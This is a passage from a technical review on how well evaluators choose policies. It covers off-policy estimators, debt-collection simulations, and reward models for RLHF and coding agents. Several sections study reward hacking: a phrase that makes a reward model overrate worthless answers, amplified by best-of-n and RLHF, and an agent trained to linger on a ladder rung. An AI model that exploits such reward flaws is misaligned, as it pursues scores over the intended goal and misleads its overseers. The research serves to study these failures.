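The guarantee covers only the three policies in the table, which were easy to tell apart. The weakest undominated policy was 52 points worse than the best. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator adjusted to familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated video.

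### How much these small tables can show

Each success rate in these tables comes from few trials. WorldGym reports ten real trials per policy and task, so the standard error of a single rate can be as high as .16. Averaging over 17 tasks gives 170 trials per policy and reduces the standard error to at most .04. The data are therefore much better for choosing one policy for all tasks than for routing. When Viola allowed for chance in both the real trials and the simulated runs, the 95% upper limit on WorldGym's routing regret was .97.

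SIMPLER's main comparison planned 27 to 75 real trials per policy on each task, but one policy completed only 2 of its 54 planned trials on the drawer task. In AgentRewardBench, the WorkArena benchmark makes up a quarter of each agent's average, but its success rates correspond to only 16 tasks. Claude solved 11 of these and Qwen 9. The experts' verdicts are also uncertain, since a second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of the attempts checked.

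Results on four or even 17 tasks are also little evidence of how well an evaluator will route new ones. If tasks are random draws from the work an evaluator will face, Viola's bound requires 120 tasks to guarantee a routing regret of at most .05 with 95% confidence, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes on them.

Viola's 702 validations of translation metrics compare more systems, and the tasks are types of text. Using a metric's scores to choose a system for each type was worse than using the best single system throughout in 587 validations and better in 86. This is a demanding comparison because identifying the best single system takes human judgments, but the metrics were rarely accurate enough to make choosing by type worthwhile.

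## What have tests of offline policy selection found?

A hospital or a lender often has years of records from its current policy and no safe way to try new ones. Off-policy evaluation uses those records to estimate how well a different policy would do. In a simulator, researchers can run every candidate to find its true value, so they can measure an estimator's error, ranking accuracy and regret on the same set of policies.

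### How the estimators work

Suppose a shop offered a discount to 20 of its 100 customers, chosen at random. Ten of those 20 bought something, as did 8 of the other 80. The shop wants to know what share of customers would buy something if it offered the discount to 80% of them.

Importance sampling gives each recorded outcome a weight, which is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The weight is .80/.20 = 4 for customers who got the discount and .20/.80 = .25 for the rest:

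Estimate = (10 × 4 + 8 × .25)/100 = .42

When an episode has several decisions, their weights multiply. Ten actions with a weight of 4 each give a weight of about a million, so a single episode can dominate the estimate. If the new policy would never take one of the recorded actions, the whole episode gets a weight of zero. Tang and Wiens describe a common workaround, evaluating a slightly altered policy that takes other actions about 1% of the time. Two newer methods, DICE and the variational power method (VPM), avoid multiplying weights across the episode. They weight each step by how often the new policy would reach that state and take that action, relative to the policy that produced the data.

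Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) trains a neural network, called a critic, to predict the total future reward Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s and following the new policy afterwards. For each recorded step with reward r and next state s′, training moves Q(s, a) toward:

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

Here π(s′) is the action the new policy would take next. The average of Q over the starting states is the policy's estimated value. This estimate usually varies less from one dataset to another than an importance-sampling estimate does, but it is biased if the critic is wrong. Another approach is to learn a world model from the records and run the policy inside it, as Ariq and Ahmad did.

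A doubly robust estimator starts from a model's predictions and uses weighted records to correct them. Suppose the shop's model predicts that 30% of customers buy with the discount and 10% buy without it. The predicted purchase rate under the new policy is then .80 × .30 + .20 × .10 = .26. But the 20 customers who got the discount made 10 purchases, 4 more than the model predicted. Each extra purchase has a weight of 4, so together they add 16/100 = .16, which brings the estimate back to .42. The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right.

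### From squared error to ranking and regret

Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill argued in 2017 that estimators should be judged by whether they identify the best policy. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared a broad range of estimators, but only by mean squared error. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, needed a good ranking more than accurate values, because they wanted to decide when to stop training a robot's policy and which settings to use without running every version.

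Fu and colleagues built the DOPE benchmark to measure absolute error, rank correlation and regret together. It has two domains of simulated control tasks:

- RL Unplugged has nine tasks, such as making a humanoid run. The candidate policies learned from the same varied records that the estimators use, so the records contain plenty of similar behaviour.
- D4RL has records from random exploration, human demonstrations or policies with limited exploration. Most candidates learned separately, by interacting with the simulator, and may behave very differently from the records.

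Each task has 10 to 96 candidates, and the researchers ran each candidate long enough to reduce the error bar on its true value to about 0.67.

The table shows each estimator's median result across tasks. Error is in each domain's reward units. Regret is a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, measured as regret@5 for RL Unplugged and regret@1 for D4RL.

| Estimator | RL Unplugged: error | Rank correlation | Regret@5 | D4RL: error | Rank correlation | Regret@1 |
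|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, autoregressive | 9.7 | .90 | .04 | – | – | – |
| FQE, distributional | 12.7 | .69 | .11 | – | – | – |
| Doubly robust | 24.6 | .55 | .30 | 412 | .26 | .25 |
| FQE, squared loss | 27.9 | .70 | .30 | 398 | .21 | .24 |
| Learned model, feed-forward | 30.1 | .64 | .24 | – | – | – |
| DICE | 31.4 | −.11 | .44 | 530 | −.19 | .38 |
| Importance sampling | 44.3 | −.17 | .54 | 604 | .23 | .18 |
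| VPM | 46.2 | .01 | .41 | 586 | −.05 | .28 |

On RL Unplugged, a learned model that predicts the next state one dimension at a time has the lowest error, the best rank correlation and the lowest regret. On D4RL, FQE has the lowest error and the doubly robust estimator has the best rank correlation, but importance sampling has the lowest regret despite having the highest error.

Importance sampling ranks first on regret only when methods are compared by median regret. Its average regret over the 39 D4RL datasets is .30, compared with .29 for FQE. Fu and colleagues compare averages, so they rank FQE first. Importance sampling often chooses very well, but its regret is above .60 on eight datasets, while FQE's is above .60 on four.

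The measures disagree most clearly on single tasks:

| Task | Estimator | Error | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand moving a ball, expert data | FQE, squared loss | 1,351 | −.57 | 1.00 |
| | Importance sampling | 2,731 | .52 | .18 |
| Fish swimming | FQE, distributional | 7.8 | .59 | .49 |
| | VPM | 31.3 | .56 | .02 |
| Robot arm inserting a ball | Learned model, autoregressive | 17.1 | −.33 | .85 |
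| | DICE | 103.5 | .19 | .44 |
| Robot arm inserting a peg | FQE, distributional | 12.7 | −.23 | .73 |
| | Importance sampling | 12.8 | −.25 | .22 |

In the first task, FQE has half the error of importance sampling but ranks the worst policy in the pool highest. In the swimming fish task, VPM has four times the error of FQE but almost no regret. In the peg task, the two estimators have nearly the same error and rank correlation, but one has more than three times the regret of the other.

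The best and worst methods can swap ranks on a particular task. Importance sampling has the lowest median rank correlation on RL Unplugged, but on the humanoid running task it reaches .91, the highest of any method. FQE with squared loss falls to −.02 on that task, and none of the five policies it ranks highest is much better than the worst policy.

Fu and colleagues plotted scores against true values for tasks where their two best estimators disagreed. When the learned model did badly, it gave all the policies similar scores. When distributional FQE did badly, it greatly overestimated the values of poor policies.

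The quality of the records mattered more than which of the better estimators was used. Rank correlation reached .69 on RL Unplugged but only .25 on D4RL, and no method worked reliably on every kind of data.

### Choosing training settings and treatments

Paine and colleagues tested the narrower problem of choosing among policies trained on the same records with different training settings. For each task, they trained 256 policies with three algorithms. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions, CRR copies them but favours those with high estimated values, and D4PG learns to take whatever actions its critic scores highest.

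Paine and colleagues first scored each policy with the critic from its own training. These critics overestimated nearly all the policies, D4PG's most of all. In the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies had the highest estimates but performed worst. This bias favours one kind of agent, so it doesn't cancel when algorithms are compared. They suggest that policies close to the recorded behaviour are easier to evaluate. The optimizer's curse may also contribute, because an algorithm that searches for the highest estimated value tends to find actions that its critic overestimates.

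Training a new critic with FQE for each finished policy reduced the overestimates. For behaviour cloning and CRR, the rank correlation then rose above .90 on most tasks, and regret@5 was often close to zero. D4PG's policies on the humanoid tasks remained hard to rank. A team can therefore make selection easier by using a training algorithm that stays close to the data.

Paine and colleagues also tried the score proposed by Irpan and colleagues, which compares the critic's values on steps from successful episodes with its values on all steps. On nearly all tasks, it ranked policies less well than FQE's estimated value did. Ranking policies by the critic's average prediction error on recorded steps worked even less well, probably because that error measures the critic's quality more than the policy's.

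Tang and Wiens compared four estimators on policies for treating simulated sepsis patients, and FQE consistently ranked the policies most accurately. But FQE takes a lot of computation because each candidate needs its own critic. Importance sampling needs only one model of clinicians' behavior for all the candidates. Tang and Wiens therefore recommend drawing up a shortlist with an estimator that takes less computation, then choosing from it with a more accurate one. The first estimator's regret@k matters more than its error because it is only used to make the shortlist.

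The estimators also have settings, and a team can't easily tell which ones work without knowing the policies' true values. Paine and colleagues did not resolve this problem for FQE, although its rankings changed little with the length of training. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) addresses the same problem.

### What regret misses when teams test a shortlist

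Regret@k counts only the best policy on a shortlist, so it doesn't measure the harm that bad policies do when a team tests the shortlist on real users.

Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, constructed two estimators, X and Y, that score the same on the usual measures. Both have a mean squared error of 11.3, a rank correlation of .413 and a regret@1 of zero, meaning that they rank the best policy first. But X underrates some nearly optimal policies, while Y overrates some poor ones. Y's top three therefore include much worse policies, which would then go to live testing.

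To detect this, Kiyohara and colleagues adapted the Sharpe ratio, which compares an investment's return with its risk:

SharpeRatio@k = (best@k − v_b) / std@k

Here best@k is the highest true value on the shortlist, v_b is the true value of the policy that collected the data, and std@k is the standard deviation of the true values on the shortlist. Suppose v_b is 10. A shortlist with true values of 20, 18 and 16 has a standard deviation of 1.63 and a ratio of (20 − 10)/1.63 = 6.1. A shortlist with true values of 20, 6 and 4 has the same regret@3, but its standard deviation is 7.12 and its ratio is 1.4.

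Kiyohara and colleagues then compared five estimators on seven control tasks. In each of ten trials per task, the estimators scored ten policies from 10,000 recorded episodes. The researchers checked whether SharpeRatio@5 and the older measures picked the same estimator as the best:

| Older measure | Trials in which it disagreed with SharpeRatio@5 |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 36 of 70 |
| Mean squared error | 42 of 70 |
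| Regret@1 | 59 of 70 |

Two unrelated ways of picking one of five estimators would disagree in about 56 trials, so regret@1 was almost no help in predicting which estimator would score best on SharpeRatio@5. Some of the disagreement may come from ties, because estimators that choose the same policy have the same regret. The results varied by task. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, squared error and rank correlation agreed with SharpeRatio@5 in every trial. On MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the estimator that scored best on squared error and regret produced one of the worst shortlists of more than three policies.

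These disagreements show that the new ratio measures something different, but it is a flawed measure of harm because the standard deviation also rises when one policy is unusually good. If the current policy is worth 10 and the shortlisted policies are worth 14, 13 and 12, the ratio is 4.9. Raising the best policy's value from 14 to 20 lowers the ratio to 2.8, although no policy on the list is worse. A team worried about harm during testing could instead look at the true values of the worst policies on the shortlist, which Kiyohara and colleagues also plot.

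The ratio also depends on how good the current policy is. In another of their examples, a cautious estimator is better by this ratio when the current policy is poor, but an estimator that ranks policies at random is better when the current policy is very good. This is because random ranking is then more likely to shortlist a policy that beats the current one.

### Hidden causes in debt collection

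All these estimators assume that the records include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. *JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when some of these influences are missing. Its simulator generates a million loans per run. For each overdue loan, a policy chooses whether to contact the borrower by text, app message, phone or home visit, and how large a discount to offer for settling the debt.

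The main study compared four policies:

- The current policy varies its contacts and offers.
- The text policy sends everyone a text with a 12.5% discount.
- The visit policy sends a collector to everyone with a 27.5% discount.
- The staged policy texts borrowers with a 2.5% discount until they are 90 days late, then switches to visits with a 27.5% discount.

Borrowers differ in ways that the records omit, such as how hard they find it to pay. In half the runs, these hidden factors also influenced how the current policy contacted people. The hardest cases then got more visits, which made visits look less effective in the records than they were. The researchers simulated two worlds. In world A, each type of contact has the same effect at every stage, and in world B, its effect changes after 90 days. Each combination had 20 runs, and the true values came from three further simulations of a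 million borrowers per run.

When no hidden factors influenced contact, the doubly robust estimates of the visit policy were right on average, within the margin of error. When hidden factors did influence contact, the estimates were about $57 too low in both worlds, or about a fifth of the policy's value. More flexible models with more borrower data made almost the same error. In a separate series of runs, the error grew from $8 to $121 as the hidden factors became stronger.

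In that series, five simple estimators gave estimates within 70 cents of each other, even when all five were badly wrong. With the records grouped as they were, the five formulas reduce to almost the same calculation, so the agreement was no evidence of accuracy.

The current policy also made 8% of its decisions at random. Estimates from these decisions alone avoided the large error, because hidden factors can't influence a random choice. But only about 1,300 to 1,400 random decisions per run matched any one candidate policy, and the estimates' confidence intervals were about three times as wide.

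Whether the error changed the choice depended on how Prado and colleagues measured value. Their score multiplies the balance of each recovered loan by one minus the first discount offered, even if the borrower later paid under a different offer. This favours policies with small first discounts, so the staged policy is best and the visit policy worst. Their other measure is the cash the borrowers actually pay, and by that measure the visit policy is best. The table gives the number of correct choices and the average regret per loan:

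| Value | World | Hidden influence on contact | Doubly robust | Random decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | A | No | 12 of 20, $6.70 | 6 of 20, $16.10 |
| Score | A | Yes | 8 of 20, $8.60 | 6 of 20, $14.90 |
| Score | B | No | 15 of 20, $3.90 | 12 of 20, $10.20 |
| Score | B | Yes | 10 of 20, $7.80 | 10 of 20, $10.50 |
| Cash | A | No | 11 of 20, $7.30 | 7 of 20, $10.70 |
| Cash | A | Yes | 1 of 20, $15.80 | 6 of 20, $11.70 |
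| Cash | B | No | 8 of 20, $4.50 | 2 of 20, $7.70 |
| Cash | B | Yes | 0 of 20, $8.50 | 4 of 20, $7.10 |

Underestimating the visit policy does little harm by the score, because it is the worst candidate. Most mistakes come from confusing the staged policy with the text policy, which is only $13 to $16 worse. When there is no hidden influence on contact, the doubly robust estimates have 90% confidence intervals $60 to $86 wide, so even unbiased estimates often rank the wrong policy first.

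When policies are judged by cash, the same kind of error affects the best policy. In world A with hidden influence, visits actually bring in $225.80 per loan, but the doubly robust estimate averages about $176, well below the current policy's $208.50. Following the estimates loses $15.80 per loan, more than the roughly $12.40 lost by picking one of the four policies at random. Over the roughly 744,000 eligible loans in a simulated portfolio, the $15.80 loss adds up to nearly $12 million.

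Using only the random decisions led to more correct choices in these cases, but the regret was about the same as for a random pick. The differences in regret between the two methods weren't statistically significant. Hidden influence did significantly increase the doubly robust method's cash regret, by an average of $6.30 per loan.

The dollar figures come from invented settings, and the cash measure leaves out the cost of contacting borrowers. In world A with hidden influence, the visit policy leads the next-best policy by about $16 per loan, so it would no longer be the best choice if it cost at least that much more per loan to carry out.

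### When ignoring context wins

Prado and colleagues also ran a larger set of tests with only the current, text and visit policies. One of the estimators was deliberately crude. It averaged the score for each action and ignored everything about the borrower. By the score, it made the best choices:

| Estimator | Correct choices | Average regret per loan |
|---|---|---|
| Average score per action, no context | 145 of 165 | $1.50 |
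| Average score per action within groups of similar loans | 108 of 165 | $4.64 |
| Doubly robust | 106 of 165 | $4.79 |
| Random decisions only, importance sampling | 86 of 165 | $10.32 |

The text policy was the best in every run, so someone who always chose it without looking at any data would have had no regret. The runs therefore didn't test whether an estimator could identify when a different policy was better. An estimator led to regret only when its errors ranked another policy above the text policy. The crude estimator probably did well because its estimates were steadier. In the runs without hidden influence on contact, its error for the text policy varied about half as much from run to run as the doubly robust estimator's.

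In a test on a different decision problem, a model that ignored context underestimated a policy's value by 44%. Low regret on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an estimator can choose well elsewhere, unless the best candidate changes between tests.

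## Do reward models that score better on tests produce better language models?

In offline policy selection, the candidates already exist when the evaluator scores them. But a reward model used to filter a language model's answers, or to train the language model, will score answers that no one had seen when the reward model was tested. Optimising for high scores also tends to find answers that the reward model overrates.

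The usual test of a reward model for text is its ranking accuracy. Someone marks one of two answers to a prompt as better, and the accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Guessing would give 50%.

Teams then use the reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a team trains a reward model on human preferences and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on average. Policy-gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), do this by sampling answers and making the ones that score above average more likely. Many teams also subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the original model.

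Optimisation can magnify a rare error. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but contains a phrase that makes the reward model give it the highest possible score, and the model ranks all other answers correctly. About 0.2% of random pairs contain one such answer, so the model ranks about 99.8% of pairs correctly. Best-of-16 sampling picks a worthless answer on 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 sampling does so on 63%.

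RLHF can go further. The language model with the best trade-off gives each answer its original probability times exp(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the phrase adds 1 point, all other answers score about the same, and β is 0.1, the odds of a worthless answer rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and 96% of the answers will contain the phrase.

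Real reward models also fail under milder optimisation. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used reward models to choose among up to 32 answers. On a set of programming problems, many of the reward models chose worse answers as the number of answers grew.

### Ten reward models, each taken as the truth

Collecting human judgments after every training run is expensive. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided this by simulating those judgments. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, Llama 3 8B, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 comparisons. The language model they optimised was also Llama 3 8B.

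They measured each result as a share of the possible gain:

Share of gain = (J − J₀)/(J* − J₀)

J₀ is the original language model's average true reward, J is the average after optimising with the imperfect reward model, and J* is the average after optimising in the same way with the true reward. If the average rises from 2 to 5 when it could have risen to 6, the share of the possible improvement achieved is .75, and the remaining .25 is the regret.

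The table shows how well ranking accuracy predicted this share:

| Agreement between accuracy and result | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | .753 | .610 |
| Pearson correlation | .752 | .640 |
| Average of 1/rank for the most accurate reward model | .633 | .517 |

The last row would be 1 if the most accurate reward model always gave the best result, and 0.5 if it always came second. Choosing the most accurate reward model therefore often meant not choosing the one that gave the best result, especially for PPO.

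In one idealised case, accuracy would be all a team needs to know for best-of-n sampling. Suppose the true rewards and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations s and e. By the formulas for the optimizer's curse, best-of-n then achieves a share s/√(s² + e²) of the possible gain, whatever n is. The reward model orders a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arctan(s/e)/180°. Combining the two gives:

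Share of gain = sin(180° × (accuracy − 1/2))

An accuracy of .75 would yield 71% of the possible gain, and .90 would yield 95%.

Wen and colleagues compared their results with a similar curve and found clear outliers. When they treated the reward model with no flipped labels as the truth, the true reward hardly fell as they optimised harder. When they treated another reward model as the truth, the true reward fell for nearly all the imperfect reward models, even though some had similar accuracy. Independent noise would slow the gains without reversing them, so the errors can't all have been independent noise.

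How well accuracy predicted results also depended on the test pairs and the subject of the prompts. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted results best when the pairs contrasted middling answers with poor ones. For PPO, which changes the language model more, pairs of good and middling answers worked better. Best-of-n results in maths had a correlation of .61 with accuracy on maths prompts, but only .29 with accuracy on chat prompts.

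Scoring five answers per prompt instead of two raised the Spearman correlation from .635 to .656 for best-of-n and from .642 to .671 for PPO. Both gains are smaller than the reported margins on the two-answer figures (about .04 and .05). When the researchers fixed the number of comparisons annotators would have to make, extra answers still helped for best-of-n but made no significant difference for PPO.

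### Tests with public reward models

Best-of-n results look more predictable in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The researchers used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers that the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT gave to each prompt in seven other benchmarks. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average score of its chosen answers on those seven benchmarks was .87.

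A correlation of .87 across 113 reward models is strong evidence that the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark can identify the best of the top few, because the models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. With so many models to choose from, the correlation alone does not usefully limit how large the regret could be.

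Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 led to similar language models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the language model, or had been trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. In these cases, some of the top reward models on the benchmark brought no improvement. The researchers advise teams to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using that reward model as it is.

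Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The language model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and one of the 16, drawn by rank, became the rejected one. Users of Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models and three unchanged ones.

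The nine trained models scored between 1172 and 1216, and the untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. One of those four had 340 billion parameters, while a reward model with 7 billion parameters raised the score to 1204.

Accuracy on individual pairs of answers predicted these scores best, with a correlation of .77. The correlation rose to .80 when the researchers judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt. Choosing the most accurate of the nine reward models, Athene-RM-70B, would also have led to the language model that people liked most. Several of the researchers had helped to develop Athene.

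The researchers had each reward model rank 20 existing language models and compared its ranking with the human one. The rank correlation had almost no relation to the quality of the language model that the reward model later produced. Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively related to that quality.

With nine reward models, a correlation of .77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly .2 to .95. That correlation is also the highest from many combinations of measures and prompt categories, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates it. DPO is also a fairly mild test, because the reward model scores only the original language model's answers, not answers written later in training.

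### Why training can be slow with perfect accuracy

A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can be a poor one for policy-gradient training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart they are.

Suppose a language model gives a good answer and a bad one with equal probability. One reward model scores them .90 and .10, and another scores them .51 and .49. Both are perfectly accurate, but the first update with the second reward model is 40 times smaller, because its gap is .02 instead of .80. Rescaling the scores would fix this case, but it doesn't help when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the likely answers and widely different scores to answers the language model rarely writes.

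Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the language model's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to:

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time by a factor of 10.

They tested the idea by training Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, served as the truth. Five imperfect reward models learned from different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers by other models. A sixth kept ArmoRM's order exactly but squeezed its scores together. All the scores were on a common scale:

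| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's answers only | .630 | .660 | .630 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | .555 | .640 | .758 |
| Trained on other answers only | .314 | .587 | .762 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | .111 | 1 | 1 |
| ArmoRM | .256 | 1 | 1 |

Training with the squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, an imperfect reward model worked better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could sometimes fall.

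After one pass, the Pearson correlation with the rise in true reward was .83 for reward variance and −.28 for accuracy on Pythia's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at .94. These figures cover only six reward models. The researchers built one of them, the squeezed model, to be accurate and slow, and it contributes to the negative correlation for accuracy.

High reward variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own scores the most, but it raised the true reward less than training with the others did, because the model was too inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between language models, so no single ranking can be right for every team.

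Accuracy also ignores the size of a mistake. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares a standard reward model with one trained on graded preferences, such as "slightly better". The model trained on graded preferences made 35% fewer ranking errors, and the average score gap in its errors was 87% smaller. But each reward model has its own scale, so part of the 87% reduction may reflect smaller scores overall.

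### An error that speeds learning

Some errors make training faster. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show how with a simple model that chooses among five answers. One is excellent but rare, one is fairly good and common, and three are bad. Training changes the model's preference for each answer at this rate:

Push = probability × (reward − average reward)

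An answer's probability grows only if its push is above the average push, weighted by probability. The table compares the correct rewards with an error that gives the fairly good answer the lowest reward:

| Answer | Starting probability | Correct reward | Push | Reward with error | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | .05 | 1 | .050 | 1 | .095 |
| Fairly good | .50 | .80 | .400 | −1 | −.050 |
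| Each bad answer | .15 | −1 | −.150 | −1 | −.015 |
| Weighted average | | 0 | .135 | −.90 | −.027 |

With the correct rewards, the excellent answer's push of .050 is below the average of .135, so its probability falls. The fairly good answer comes to dominate because the model gives it ten times as often as the excellent one. With the error in the rewards, the excellent answer's push is far above the average, and its probability rises from the start.

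If training continues in this way, the correct rewards reduce the excellent answer's probability to about .0002 before it recovers. Reaching .90 takes more than a thousand times as long with the correct rewards as with the error. The error does slight harm at first, because the fairly good answer also loses probability to the bad ones and the true average dips.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer starts out rare enough. Their proof assumes that there is only one prompt, that updates are exact, and that learning about one answer doesn't affect the others. If the model treats the excellent answer and the fairly good one as similar, learning to give one also makes the other more likely, and the delay may disappear.

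By the same reasoning, some errors are harmless. An answer that scores below the language model's current average usually becomes less likely, so its exact score hardly matters unless it is the best answer. Errors on extremely rare answers also matter little when training is limited. The worthless answers in the earlier example were common enough to be dangerous at one in 1,000, but at one in a billion, the model would probably never produce them during training.

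One familiar harmful error is giving a bad answer the highest score. A bad answer with a middling score can also do harm if it is common, because training may get stuck on it as it did on the fairly good answer.

Partial credit can have this effect. In one experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that followed both taught the model both instructions in about half the runs and neither in the rest.

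### Accuracy that ignores harmless mistakes

Shang and colleagues used these results to adjust ranking accuracy. Suppose a language model's answers to a prompt have an average score of 5, and the reward model gives the better of two test answers a 2 and the worse one a 3. The order is wrong, but training would make both answers less likely. Their "harm-aware" accuracy counts a wrong order as a mistake only if the worse answer scores at least as high as the language model's average, so it doesn't count this one.

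They then trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, separately with each of 13 public reward models, again treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. For each accuracy measure, they chose the reward model that scored highest and calculated the regret as a percentage of the largest rise in true reward from any of the 13. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy usually led to lower regret than choosing by ordinary accuracy, and harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation with the rise in true reward. But the correlations stayed below .4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to likely answers didn't consistently help.

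Wen and colleagues found a higher correlation of .61 for PPO, probably because their reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong. Public reward models also differ in size, training data and original language model, and accuracy doesn't capture how these differences affect training.

The researchers measured all these accuracies on the prompts used in training. When they used RewardBench 2 instead, the correlations were negative and the regret was high. A team that plans to use policy-gradient training should therefore test reward models on its own prompts. Even then, any measure based on rankings may be limited, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one answer is than another.

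### Rewarding a step toward the goal

A reward model can be nearly right everywhere that a good agent goes and still lead training to the worst possible agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct such a case with three states:

- In the ordinary state, the reward is 0. If the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches the intermediate state.
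- In the intermediate state, the reward is −1 per step. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- At the goal, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the ordinary state.

The best policy always moves on, and its average reward per step is:

ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

With ε = .01 and M = 20, this is .186. The worst policy stays in the intermediate state and gets −1 per step.

The intermediate state is unpleasant but valuable, because the goal is one step away. Its future value, relative to the ordinary state, is 18.6, and the goal's is 19.8. Now suppose a learned reward is nine parts true reward and one part future value:

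Intermediate state: .9 × (−1) + .1 × 18.6 = .96

Goal: .9 × 20 + .1 × 19.8 = 19.98

By this measure, the best policy earns only .205 per step, because it spends most of its time waiting in the ordinary state, while staying in the intermediate state earns .96. Training therefore produces the policy that stays in the intermediate state, which has a true reward of −1, and the regret is 1.19. With these numbers, a mixture with about 6% future value is enough to make training choose the wrong policy.

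A test on records of the best policy would hardly reveal the problem. That policy spends about 1% of its time in the intermediate state, so the learned reward has an average error of only 0.02 per step. The error becomes large once training produces an agent that stays in that state.

Rewards learned from human preferences can include future value. The standard method assumes that people comparing two short clips of an agent judge only the rewards within the clips, but they may prefer the clip that ends closer to success. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the method learns the future value plus a constant. They also point to an experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In "Montezuma's Revenge", the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung.

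The failure requires a goal that the agent can rarely reach and an intermediate state where it can stay. The proof covers only the three-state example, and the researchers expect that real learned rewards won't be such an exact mixture.

### Reward models for coding agents

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compares how well reward models for coding agents work in selection and in training. The models read an agent's whole attempt to repair a program and estimate the probability that it succeeded. Two early versions, A and B, were almost equally good at choosing among attempts on SWE-bench Verified, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. In reinforcement learning, however, the agent trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

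Best-of-n sampling uses only the highest score for each task, but training uses the scores of all the attempts. A was better at separating successes from failures overall. Its AUC, the probability that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one, was .095 higher than B's. A's scores were also closer to the real success rates, with a calibration error about a third of B's.

The researchers later trained agents with a better reward model, with software tests, with both, and with a poorly calibrated reward model that was about as good at selection. The table gives the success rates on four other benchmarks, in percent:

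| Feedback in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reward model | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Reward model only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

A team that compared the reward models only by best-of-n results could have lost about a third to a half of the agent's successes. But the weak reward model had both a lower AUC and worse calibration, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Wen and colleagues found that calibration error was almost unrelated to the outcome for chat models, with Spearman correlations of .17 for best-of-n and .06 for PPO. Shum and colleagues also calculated AUC on attempts pooled from all tasks, so a reward model can raise its AUC by recognising which tasks are easy.

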